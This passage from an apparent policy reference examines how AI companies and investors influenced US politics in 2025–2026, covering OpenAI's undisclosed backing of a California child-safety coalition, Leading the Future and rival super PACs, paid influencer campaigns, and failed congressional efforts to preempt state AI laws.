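In March, the committee's public affairs firms began asking groups to endorse "core policy principles for AI child safety" instead, and presented the effort as community-led. The emails did not mention OpenAI and no longer carried the small-print disclosure. The firms most likely dropped the disclosure because the law required it on material for a ballot measure but not on a request to endorse general principles. The Standard described the principles as "vague but fairly uncontroversial", which may help explain why groups signed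 without asking many questions.

The coalition launched publicly on 17 March with 14 member organisations. Neither its home page nor its membership page mentioned OpenAI. Two members resigned after learning of OpenAI's role, and a third first heard of it when the Standard called. One non-profit leader described "a very grimy feeling" and called the emails "pretty misleading", but did not accuse the senders of lying. It is unclear what the other eleven members knew.

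The emails also named state Assembly members' offices as collaborators. The members told the Standard they had not spoken to the coalition about any bill. One office did not know who belonged to the coalition.

Some press coverage went further than the evidence. Wilkins's headline, *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding*, suggests that OpenAI paid for the groups' own work, but none of the accounts identifies a payment to a coalition member. The article also describes the coalition as a way to appeal to federal regulators, although its campaign concerned California law.

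Both Zukas and Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* suggested that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, could profit from the measure because he also chairs World, a company with an age-verification product. The filed text only weakly supports this. AI companies could have complied without buying anything from World, by relying on an estimate of the user's age range or an age signal from an operating system or app store.

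### Where OpenAI's name appeared

OpenAI's role was public from the start, but mostly in places where the groups receiving the emails had no reason to look.

| Place | Was OpenAI named? |
|---|---|
| Law firm's cover letter to the state, 8 January | No |
| Joint announcement with Common Sense, 9 January | Yes |
| State campaign finance records | Yes, as a $10 million donor |
| Body of the February emails | No |
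| Flyer attached to the February emails | Yes, in small print |
| Body of the March emails | No |
| Coalition's home page and membership page | No |

*November 2026 Pending & Circulating Ballot*, a list from California's campaign finance regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC), shows OpenAI OpCo, LLC as the only donor in support of the initiative, at $10,000,000. The list includes only donors who gave more than $10,000, so smaller ones could be missing. Gizmodo reported OpenAI's pledge but not how much it had paid, which the FPPC entry shows. The FPPC lists the measure as the "AI Companion Chatbot" act, so anyone searching for its public name could miss the entry.

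People use "hidden sponsor" for different situations. A sponsor may appear in no public record, as can happen when a company gives to a social welfare group that keeps its donors private. It may appear in an official filing but not in the message the public receives. Or the message may name the sponsor, but readers may not notice.

A careful reader could have found OpenAI's name on the February flyer. By March, the emails and the website did not name the company, so readers would have had to search the news or the state's records to learn that it was a sponsor.

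Tom Lyon, a University of Michigan professor who studies corporate political influence, told the Standard that the website met the "classic definition of astroturfing", the practice of making a sponsored campaign look grassroots. The coalition also fits this reference's definition of a front group because its public identity concealed its funder.

The best evidence against that label is that OpenAI had openly backed the measure in January, when its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, spoke to the press about the partnership. NBC Bay Area also reported that OpenAI was joining forces with the coalition, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. OpenAI was therefore not hiding its support for the policy, but that doesn't excuse the emails, which asked organisations to lend their names without telling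 them who was paying.

OpenAI had not answered Gizmodo's questions about the coalition when Gizmodo published its article. In a letter to Newsom that August, OpenAI (2026) claimed credit for its "leadership on the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act" but did not mention the coalition. Ann O'Leary, the OpenAI vice president who signed the letter, had asked for "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations" during the company's dispute with its critics, The Decoder reported.

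### What became of the measure

California cleared the initiative for signature gathering on 10 February 2026. It needed 546,651 valid signatures, verified by 25 June, to reach the November ballot. After Common Sense met with opponents that month, the backers put the initiative on hold and pursued legislation instead.

In March, after the initiative was put on hold, EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw it completely. EPIC said the measure would limit families' ability to sue and let companies write the rules for harms they had caused. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teen suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations. An initiative on hold can still put pressure on legislators, who may prefer to pass their own compromise rather than risk a law they would struggle to amend.

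The initiative never qualified for the ballot. On 26 March, Common Sense Media's founder, Jim Steyer, endorsed a new chatbot bill by Senator Steve Padilla and Assembly members Rebecca Bauer-Kahan and Buffy Wicks (Common Sense Media, *Statement on New Legislation in California to Protect Kids from Unsafe AI*, 2026). The same three legislators were behind SB 1119, which OpenAI "strongly" supported in its August letter. Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026).

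SB 1119 is stricter than the initiative in at least two ways. It limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, while the initiative would have required only a tool that let parents set limits. It also exposes chatbot companies to legal liability if they fail to act on a threat of self-harm. The initiative provided for enforcement by the attorney general.

Still, the initiative had included most of the provisions that OpenAI praised in its letter, such as age checks, independent audits, parental controls and limits on targeted advertising. So the company got much of the framework it had promoted. How much the coalition contributed is unknown. OpenAI and Common Sense could lobby the legislature themselves, and the Assembly members named in the coalition's emails said they hadn't discussed any bill with it.

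### The American Edge Project

Meta's funding of the American Edge Project took longer to document. The project is a social welfare group, so it can keep its donors private. The Washington Post reported in May 2020 that Meta, then called Facebook, was helping to set the group up. Two years later, the newspaper reported from a tax filing that Facebook had been the only source of the group's first $4 million, received between December 2019 and October 2020.

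Reporters had already found the connection, but the tax filing showed that the group had no other funder in that period, which matters more for judging whether it was a broad coalition. This information became public about 19 months after the period ended, whereas the FPPC updates its lists of ballot measure donors weekly, and more often just before an election.

The group was also easier to investigate than most because it had a single donor. When one gift makes up all of a year's contributions, a reporter needs to identify only one giver, and the company may confirm the gift when asked. The same return might reveal very little if the group had ten donors.

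The American Edge Project has long argued that heavy regulation of American technology companies would help China. It has said the same about regulating AI, and has urged the United States to lead in openly released models. This position suited its funder, Meta, which had released the weights of its Llama models. The argument may be correct, but a reader who knew only the group's name would not have known that the argument also served Meta's interests.

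### What a sponsor gains by staying in the background

Legislators expect a company to oppose rules that would cost it money, so they may discount what its lobbyists tell them. The same request can sound more credible from a group concerned with children or national security. This effect depends partly on legislators not knowing who funds the group.

A coalition's member list can also make support look broader than it is. Fourteen organisations appear to have each decided separately to back a policy, but if three of them did not know who was behind the request, the list overstates how many made an informed decision. The startups that opposed SB 1047 raised a similar problem, though the organizer of their campaign, Y Combinator, had at least signed its own letter.

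A front group can also let a company avoid taking a public position. OpenAI gained little from this in California because it had publicly endorsed the measure. The benefit could be greater with a frontier AI safety bill. A developer that says it welcomes regulation could pay another group to attack each specific bill without having to explain the apparent contradiction to legislators, customers or staff.

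CalMatters reported that another initiative proposed for the same ballot would have let a state commission slow or stop AI development if it suspected a catastrophic risk. A developer could have built a coalition against that proposal in much the same way, with emails about jobs or research instead of child safety. None of the reporting suggests that OpenAI did so.

### The case for judging the policy on its merits

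Ballot campaigns in California can be very expensive. Uber, Lyft and other gig-work companies spent $200 million on a single initiative in 2020, according to CalMatters. A non-profit that wants to take a proposal to the voters may need a corporate partner to help fund the campaign, and the partner will want some say over the text.

A policy isn't wrong just because a company funded the campaign for it. Padilla called the merged initiative a significant breakthrough, although he thought the legislature should handle the subject. CITED's objections to the definition of severe harm would have been just as strong if a charity had paid for the campaign.

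This defends the measure well, but it is a weaker defence of how the coalition collected endorsements. An endorsement is evidence that an organisation considered a proposal and chose to support it, and some organisations take the funder into account when they choose. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after he discovered OpenAI's involvement. He told the Standard that the company should step aside and leave decisions about regulating AI to parents, advocates and public health experts, Wilkins reported.

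The coalition could have named OpenAI in the first line of its emails while keeping the same funder and principles. It would probably have attracted fewer members, since two resigned once they learned of OpenAI's funding, but legislators could have put more trust in the members it had.

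## Leading the Future, its rivals and Build American AI

Leading the Future is the AI industry's largest election-spending network. Fortune (2025) reported that it launched in August 2025 with a plan to spend $100 million on AI-friendly politicians of both parties. Only part of the network has to name its donors, so its funding is harder to trace than that of the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, whose backing by OpenAI appears in California's campaign records.

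### How the network fits together

Leading the Future is a super PAC that raises most of its network's reported money and passes it on. Think Big spends on Democratic races, and American Mission supports Republicans. In October 2026, a fourth super PAC, Building the Future, started running ads for candidates who favor data centers. Build American AI, a social welfare group, runs ads about policy.

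The amounts below, in millions of dollars, come from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a tracker that the writer Molly White builds from Federal Election Commission (FEC) data.

| Body | Must name donors? | Raised | Spent on races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Yes | 75.1 | – |
| Think Big | Yes | 5.5 | 18.7 |
| American Mission | Yes | 0.25 | 16.3 |
| Building the Future | Yes | 0 | 2.5 |
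| Build American AI | No | Not public | Not public |

The "raised" column evidently leaves out transfers within the network, since American Mission spent $16.3 million but is listed as raising only $250,000. In the second quarter of 2026, Leading the Future sent $10 million each to American Mission and Think Big, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

Leading the Future made a smaller transfer to Build American AI, the part of the network that can keep its donors private. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found in FEC data that it had given the group $500,000 by the end of 2025. A reader can trace that money to the few people who funded the super PAC that year, but it is much harder to see what Build American AI spent it on.

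### Who gave, and how much

Three households gave about 93 percent of the super PACs' $80.8 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $12.5 million in August 2025 and another $12.5 million in February 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million in September 2025. Ron Conway, who had opposed New York's RAISE Act, gave $500,000.

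Leading the Future raised $50.1 million in 2025 and $25 million in the first quarter of 2026. Those amounts add up to its total for the election cycle, so it reported almost no new money after March.

In April, the network said that Leading the Future and its affiliated groups had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That is about $60 million more than the super PACs ever reported. Some of the difference could be pledges, but much of it is probably money given to Build American AI, which had about $50 million in cash by late August, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026).

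The super PACs can't have supplied most of that $50 million. They spent $37.6 million on 50 federal races and had just over $20 million left after the election, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). The rest of their money, about $23 million, had to cover staff, consultants, state races and transfers. Even if all of it had gone to Build American AI, more than half of the group's cash would have come from donors it doesn't have to name.

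Some of the super PACs' spending is also hard to trace. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) announced an FEC complaint that accuses American Mission and Think Big of paying shell companies to conceal how they spend their money. If the complaint is right, the public knows who funded the super PACs but not which firms they ultimately paid. The Intercept later found that the network had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Leading the Future did not answer The Intercept's request for comment.

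Campaign Legal Center's total of over $180 million counts gifts from both sides rather than spending. It includes gifts to super PACs and to groups that keep their donors private, and the named donors include OpenAI, Anthropic, Sam Altman, Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. The $75 million from the three households, $20 million from Anthropic and $1 million from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, account for only $96 million. The rest must come from other gifts, possibly including OpenAI's $10 million for the California ballot measure.

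### The other funders and their aims

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. The preemption bills in Congress have the same aim. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight*, the group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say state rules such as New York's would "handcuff" the country's ability to lead on AI jobs and innovation.

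Public First, the main rival of Leading the Future, wants stronger safeguards and is organised in much the same way. Citation Needed's *Networks* lists three super PACs: Public First itself, Jobs and Democracy, which supports Democrats, and Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans. All three are affiliated with Public First Action, a social welfare group.

Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action in February 2026 and said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines", according to WYSU (2026), a public radio station. Public First Action opposes federal attempts to freeze state laws without adequate federal safeguards. Critics have suggested that the policies Anthropic supports would benefit its business.

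The donors behind Public First's election spending are harder to identify than those behind Leading the Future's. By July, Public First's three super PACs had raised $9.2 million from outside the network but had spent $20.8 million. Most of the difference evidently came from Public First Action, which gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy in the second quarter alone. More than half of the spending therefore came from a group that doesn't have to name its donors. Leading the Future's super PACs raised more than enough from named donors to pay for all their election ads.

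Anthropic's money may not have directly paid for any of Public First's election spending. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, an analysis for The Intercept, that the company barred Public First Action from using its money on elections. But a restricted gift can still help a campaign indirectly by covering salaries and issue ads, which frees other donations for elections.

Individuals at the AI companies also gave to Public First. Amodei gave $1 million to the super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million. Some OpenAI employees were funding opponents of a network that OpenAI's president had helped fund.

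The Innovation Council, led by a former deputy chief of staff in President Trump's White House, joined the contest in March 2026. It set a target of spending $100 million to promote the administration's AI agenda, according to Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026). An associated group, Innovation Council Action, doesn't disclose its donors. On the other side, Guardrails Alliance, a small super PAC backed by tech workers, had nearly $400,000 in mid-2026.

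Meta set up its own committees for state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and one in California. Counts of spending on congressional races exclude this money and some of Leading the Future's spending, such as its funding of a PAC that supported Byron Donalds for governor of Florida.

*Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) used White's tracker to put AI super PAC spending on congressional races at $79 million across 68 seats. Leading the Future's $37.6 million is just under half of that, so the two sides were probably close to even. Gage's count put the safety-minded and populist super PACs well ahead, but it includes only $27.9 million for their opponents, almost $10 million less than the tracker shows for Leading the Future alone.

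### Paid influencers and warnings about China

Build American AI launched with plans to spend at least $10 million on advertising by the following spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda*. Some of its money also went to social media influencers. The journalist Taylor Lorenz learned of the influencer campaign when she was offered money to take part, and described it in WIRED's *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers* in May 2026.

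In the campaign's first phase, lifestyle influencers promoted American AI and innovation. In the second, marketing agencies offered deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presented China's progress in AI as a threat. A staffer at one agency, SM4, told Lorenz that the goal was to shift public debate subtly. Suggested themes included risks to jobs, data privacy and national security, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

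To judge such a video, viewers need to know that someone paid for it and who did. A label such as "ad" gives only the first. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026) called the videos "undisclosed influencer ads" and said the vendors had sought out left-of-center influencers. The group campaigns against the industry, and its press release doesn't distinguish between failing to label a video as an ad and failing to name its sponsor.

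A later investigation does make that distinction. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified more than 80 influencers on X whom someone had probably paid to promote articles favourable to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most of the posts didn't mention a sponsor. One labelled itself an ad and named Build American AI. (Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, one of the critics OpenAI subpoenaed.)

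Shortly before the WIRED article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project reported that Build American AI was paying a contractor that used AI "journalists" to attack the industry's critics. According to the newsletter Obsolete, Leading the Future replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it no longer worked with the vendor. The reply did not concern the influencers.

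A video that warns about China without naming a candidate generally doesn't have to appear in FEC reports, and lobbying reports don't cover grassroots campaigns. Build American AI's tax return for 2026 might name SM4, but only if the agency is among its largest contractors.

### How closely OpenAI is tied to the network

OpenAI denies any corporate tie to the super PAC or to Build American AI and says it has given neither of them money "or any other support". In a June statement, it added that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity and that the company does not direct Leading the Future or have any view into its operations.

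The FEC data are consistent with the denial of funding, at least for the super PACs. The Brockmans are listed as individuals, and their $25 million accounts for all the money that White's tracker links to OpenAI. Campaign Legal Center's list of donors includes OpenAI itself, but the company's $10 million for the California measure could explain that.

The company's denial of "any other support" is harder to accept. The Wall Street Journal, as quoted by Obsolete, reported that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, took part in the early conversations that led to the network. WIRED reported that Lehane "helped set up" Leading the Future. Lehane says he isn't involved in its daily operations or decisions and has given it no feedback since the launch. His statement may well be true, but it doesn't cover his role before the launch, and a senior executive's help in setting up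 the group would normally count as support.

Brockman has also connected his political donations to OpenAI's work. He told WIRED that they served the company's founding mission.

The only direct evidence of money from OpenAI is a text message that Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, sent to a reporter at Transformer in June. He referred to OpenAI as a funder, which the company again denied. Leamer could have meant Brockman. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist, said people in Washington often conflate the two, and that congressional offices regularly say "OpenAI wants" and then describe what Leading the Future wants. Build American AI's donor list could settle the question, but the group doesn't have to publish it.

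OpenAI endorsed a state safety bill in Illinois, while Leading the Future spent millions against an author of New York's. This public difference supports OpenAI's claim that it doesn't direct the network, but the company could still benefit from the network's work. New York Times reporter Teddy Schleifer argued that a company can disown an executive's personal donation, or take credit for it when that is useful.

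### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future's biggest target was Bores, the New York Assembly member who had sponsored the RAISE Act and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th Congressional District. Think Big spent about $8.2 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him by Fortune's figures, or about $13 million if Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks' spending on the race is right. Sledge's total is 42 percent of what the two networks spent on all primaries.

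Leading the Future had spent money to defeat Bores, but he lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The network didn't celebrate, which Nathan Calvin of Encode took as a sign that it knew it had not caused the defeat (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026)). Its silence could also have been tactical, since claiming credit might have drawn attention to the money. Public First's side lost despite outspending the network by more than three to two.

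More than $40 million of outside money went into the race, nearly half of it from groups outside the two AI networks, so the race alone can't show whether the ads against Bores worked. Bores said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

### Why the win rate says little

In July, a CNBC article republished by Rep. Lieu's office counted 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed. Of these, 25 had won their primaries, two had not yet faced voters, and one, Jesse Jackson Jr. of Illinois, had lost. Every candidate Public First had backed, except Bores, had also won.

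Rates like these are easy to achieve by supporting candidates who are likely to win anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC on which Leading the Future modelled itself. Fairshake said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's slightly different count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. It would have won 80 percent of its races even if it had lost every competitive one.

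Counting races also gives a small gift in a safe seat the same weight as an expensive campaign in a close one. Fairshake had a 92 percent success rate, but about half of its $154.5 million supported candidates who lost.

A candidate's win may not reflect voters' opinions about AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission spent about $372,000 on an ad for Chris Gober, a Texas Republican, that called him a "MAGA warrior" and never explicitly mentioned AI. Gober won his primary.

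The general election adds only a few real tests. Sledge found that by late October, 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, whereas most of the two networks' primary money had gone to competitive races. These are some of the competitive races Sataua describes.

| Race | Network | Spending | Candidate backed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million | Darline Graham (R) | Lost |
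| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future | $590,000 | Aaron Flint (R) | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future | $260,000 | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Public First | $857,000 | Scott Singer (R) | Lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First | $274,000 | Pete Ricketts (R) | Won |

About 95 percent of the $5.65 million Leading the Future spent in these three races supported losing candidates, mostly Graham. WIRED reported that the network spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. The $5.65 million is more than half that amount, but it covers the whole election cycle and may include primary spending.

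The losses don't prove that the network's support was useless or harmful. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that Republicans had a bad year and lost control of Congress. Most Republicans backed by either AI network in the closest races lost, which suggests that party mattered more than a candidate's position on AI rules.

But opponents did use the network's support against candidates. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline". In North Carolina, an ad attacked the Republican Laurie Buckhout for being backed by an AI super PAC, and she lost too. Tech Oversight Project's *The AI Election* (2026) found 136 federal and governors' races with ads about holding technology companies accountable. Most of those ads were about data centers, the cost of living or political corruption, so they are weak evidence of whether voters want developers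 to test frontier models.

A super PAC can influence legislators without winning elections. Spending a little on a safe incumbent can earn goodwill, and the prospect of millions in attack ads can discourage a legislator from sponsoring a bill. White argues that crypto's leverage in Congress depended largely on fear, which its losses have reduced. The same may apply to AI. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported, though Leading the Future still had enough money left for two more campaigns like the one against Bores.

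## The attempts in Congress to override state AI laws

One of Leading the Future's main aims is a single federal standard that overrides stricter state laws. Politicians in Washington have proposed several versions since May 2025, but Congress had not passed any by December 2026.

| Attempt | State laws affected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| House budget bill, May 2025 | All AI laws, for ten years | The Senate rewrote it |
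| Senate budget text, June 2025 | AI laws in states that took certain broadband money | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Defense bill, late 2025 | AI laws in general | Left out of the final bill |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; it relied on lawsuits and funding conditions | Signed |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development | A recommendation to Congress |
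| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws on AI development, for three years | A draft, followed by a narrower bill |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on transparency, audits and incident reports | No floor vote; its authors are revising it |

### The budget bill

The House passed the first version of the ban on 22 May 2025 as part of the Republicans' tax-and-spending bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The ban would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing any law on AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *No state AI law moratorium in One Big Beautiful Bill Act*. It would have covered California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, though neither had become law yet.

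Senate Republicans had to rewrite the ban to pass it through reconciliation, which lets the Senate pass a budget bill with a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, every provision in such a bill must relate directly to the budget, so Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz made the ban a condition on federal money. His version, described in Fulton's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*, added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays for internet connections in places that lack them. States that wanted the money would have to stop enforcing their AI laws.

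Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, disagreed about how much money was at stake. Cruz said only the new $500 million carried the condition, while Cantwell said the text could still put all $42.45 billion of the program at risk, as Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz, Cantwell Still at Odds on AI Moratorium and BEAD Funding* (2025) reported. Cruz revised the text in late June and began calling it a "voluntary" and "temporary pause", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025). The Senate parliamentarian ruled that the text complied with the Byrd rule.

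As voting on amendments began, Cruz struck a deal with Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had been a main critic of the provision. Mintz's *Senate Strikes 10-Year AI State Law Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025) describes the deal as a five-year pause under which states could enforce general laws as long as these did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. More than 130 child-safety, consumer and other groups objected to the new version too. The deal collapsed, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the provision. The Senate agreed early on 1 July, and President Trump signed the rest of the bill three days later.

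### Who is on the supporters' list

A few days before the vote, the Senate Commerce Committee posted a list of the provision's supporters with 41 entries. The press release that introduced it, *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support*, shows that the list concerns the Senate text with the optional $500 million program, so it is not evidence that anyone on it backed the House's outright ban or the five-year deal with Blackburn. The committee published a separate list that September for Cruz's later framework and the SANDBOX Act.

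The supporters quoted in the release differed in what they asked for. The US Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Technology Association wanted a ten-year moratorium. The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI) praised the $500 million for infrastructure and a "predictable national framework" but did not mention a moratorium in the quoted passage. The National Retail Federation wanted to temporarily halt enforcement of existing and future laws.

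The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* is also much broader than the AI industry. Its 41 entries break down roughly as follows:

- 12 general business groups or associations from other industries, including the Meat Institute and the National Apartment Association. One entry stands for nearly 200 state and local chambers of commerce.
- 9 think tanks and conservative campaign groups, such as the Cato Institute and Americans for Prosperity.
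- 8 technology associations, including TechNet, NetChoice, ITI and the American Innovators Network.
- 6 companies in energy, data centers, networks and other fields.
- 2 AI developers, Google and Meta.
- 2 investors, Andreessen Horowitz (listed with Marc Andreessen) and General Catalyst.
- 2 government officials, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House AI adviser David Sacks.

Google is on this list but was missing from the September one, so its absence there evidently didn't mean it had no view on preemption. Microsoft was on the September list but not this one, and Amazon was on neither.

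OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia aren't on the June list either. But all seven companies in this reference's table of trade association members have recently belonged to at least one association on the list. For OpenAI and Anthropic, that association is TechNet.

The list is also incomplete. INCOMPAS (2025), which represents internet and network companies, praised Cruz's text on 6 June but is not on it. Neither is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which later became one of the most vocal supporters of preemption.

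### Comparing the list with lobbying reports

The Fulcrum put the number of clients that lobbied on the budget bill, H.R. 1, in the second quarter of 2025 at 2,145, so the useful entries are those that also mention AI. For a few organisations, the two records compare like this:

| Organisation | On the June list? | Subject in its second-quarter report |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes | AI |
| Meta | Yes | AI |
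| Amazon | No | AI |
| Anthropic | No | AI provisions of H.R. 1 |
| Encode | No | H.R. 1 and preemption of state AI laws |
| Demand Progress | No | H.R. 1 and preemption of state AI laws |

Google and Meta appear in both records, but this is weak evidence that they lobbied on the moratorium. The lobbying subjects come from Axios' summary of the filings, and "AI" could refer to the moratorium, copyright or government contracts. The US Chamber and ITI also signed, and both had dozens of registered AI lobbyists that year, but an annual count doesn't show whether they worked on this provision.

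Some supporters had no lobbying to report. Lutnick and Sacks worked for the government, so they were neither lobbyists nor lobbying clients. A think tank or a local chamber of commerce can also issue a statement without making a lobbying contact.

The clearest entries in the lobbying filings come from organisations that did not sign. Anthropic listed "provisions related to artificial intelligence" in H.R. 1 and, separately, a "Federal Artificial Intelligence Framework". It reported contacts with both chambers, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Office of Science and Technology Policy. In June 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

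*2025 second_quarter Filing* (2025), a report on Congress.wiki, mentions the "AI moratorium" twice, once beside spectrum auctions and corporate taxes and once in a long list of telecommunications issues. Tying state AI laws to broadband money had given the telecommunications industry a reason to lobby for or against the moratorium.

Among the opponents, Encode AI listed "digital infrastructure grants" together with preemption and contacted only the Senate on that entry, which fits the Senate's version of the provision. Demand Progress, a progressive group, listed the subject under five issue codes in its quarterly report and once described it as a "proposal to stop states from regulating Artificial Intelligence". On 25 June it also published a joint letter, *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), which rejected every version of the moratorium in advance. Americans for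 Responsible Innovation (ARI) also named H.R. 1 in its filings.

Many of the most important opponents of the moratorium do not appear in lobbying filings, because the LDA does not cover public officials who contact Congress in their official capacity. In a statement published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), Cantwell said that 40 state attorneys general opposed the moratorium. A count based on filings would leave out these officials, whose powers the moratorium would have suspended.

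The creative industries had a stake because some states protect performers from imitations of their voice or appearance. Cruz's committee insisted that its text preserved state laws on likeness and publicity rights, evidently to meet that concern. It also promised to leave technology-neutral child safety laws alone. Child-safety groups still opposed the provision, which suggests they didn't trust the exemption.

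### Why the coalition lost

Two of the supporters, Meta and Google, together spent $9 million on federal lobbying that quarter, 180 times Encode's $50,000, though both totals also cover other subjects.

The coalition lacked united Republican support, and the industry could not easily dismiss the Republican critics as supporters of heavy regulation. With 53 Republicans in the Senate, the Democrats needed only four of them to remove the provision. Axios (2025) reported that Josh Hawley was already planning an amendment with Democrats in early June. FGS Global (2025), a consultancy, listed Blackburn and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene among the other Republican critics, who called the provision federal overreach. The House Freedom Caucus, a hard-line conservative group, argued in a memo to senators that Washington should not prevent states from regulating AI, according to the Senate Commerce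 Committee.

Connecting the ban to BEAD got it past the parliamentarian under the budget procedure, but made it harder for senators from rural states to support, because their states might lose broadband grants. Cruz's supporters could argue about how to read the condition, but a senator who feared for those grants had little reason to take the risk.

The ban's breadth also united groups that rarely work together. A ban on only frontier AI safety rules would have given a child-safety group or a record label much less reason to object. Many of the business groups on the list probably cared more about the bill's tax provisions, so they had little reason to delay it to save the moratorium.

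The 99 votes to remove the provision exaggerate the Senate's opposition to preemption. Once the deal with Blackburn collapsed, the provision was going to lose, and nobody gained by voting for it. Cruz himself voted to remove it. Supporters of preemption were trying again within months.

### The defense bill and the executive order

The second attempt used the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* describes the threat to add a provision limiting states' power to pass AI laws. Trump publicly supported the idea, but Congress passed the bill without such a provision.

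On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which required the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the order also cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from BEAD broadband money not needed for building networks. Less than six months earlier, the Senate had refused to make broadband money depend on state AI laws.

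Issue One says the order empowered Sacks, one of the two officials on the June list, to organise the task force. It also says that he and his firm, Craft Ventures, still controlled more than 400 investments in AI-related companies. That is a potential conflict of interest, but it doesn't show that his investments determined his position.

Public Citizen's *Robo-Trump* (2025) attributes the industry's influence on the administration mainly to money. It counts at least $764.5 million in political spending by technology executives and investors since the start of the 2024 election cycle. Nearly half came from Elon Musk, whose interests extend well beyond AI laws, so the total is a poor measure of spending on preemption. Bloomberg Government made the more modest claim that AI companies could cite the order as a sign of their growing clout.

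The order cannot repeal a state law. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, made this argument within days of the signing. The administration has still had some success by putting pressure on states:

- In Colorado, the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over the state's 2024 AI Act, which concerned high-risk uses rather than frontier models. Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement on 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled. EPIC said it removed many testing requirements. Colorado had already postponed the original law in 2025, so the lawsuits probably weren't the only reason.
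- In Utah, a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican, died in the state Senate after the White House sent a letter that called it "unfixable". Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).
- The Federal Trade Commission voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comments on a statement that federal rules could implicitly override laws like Colorado's. EPIC replied that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

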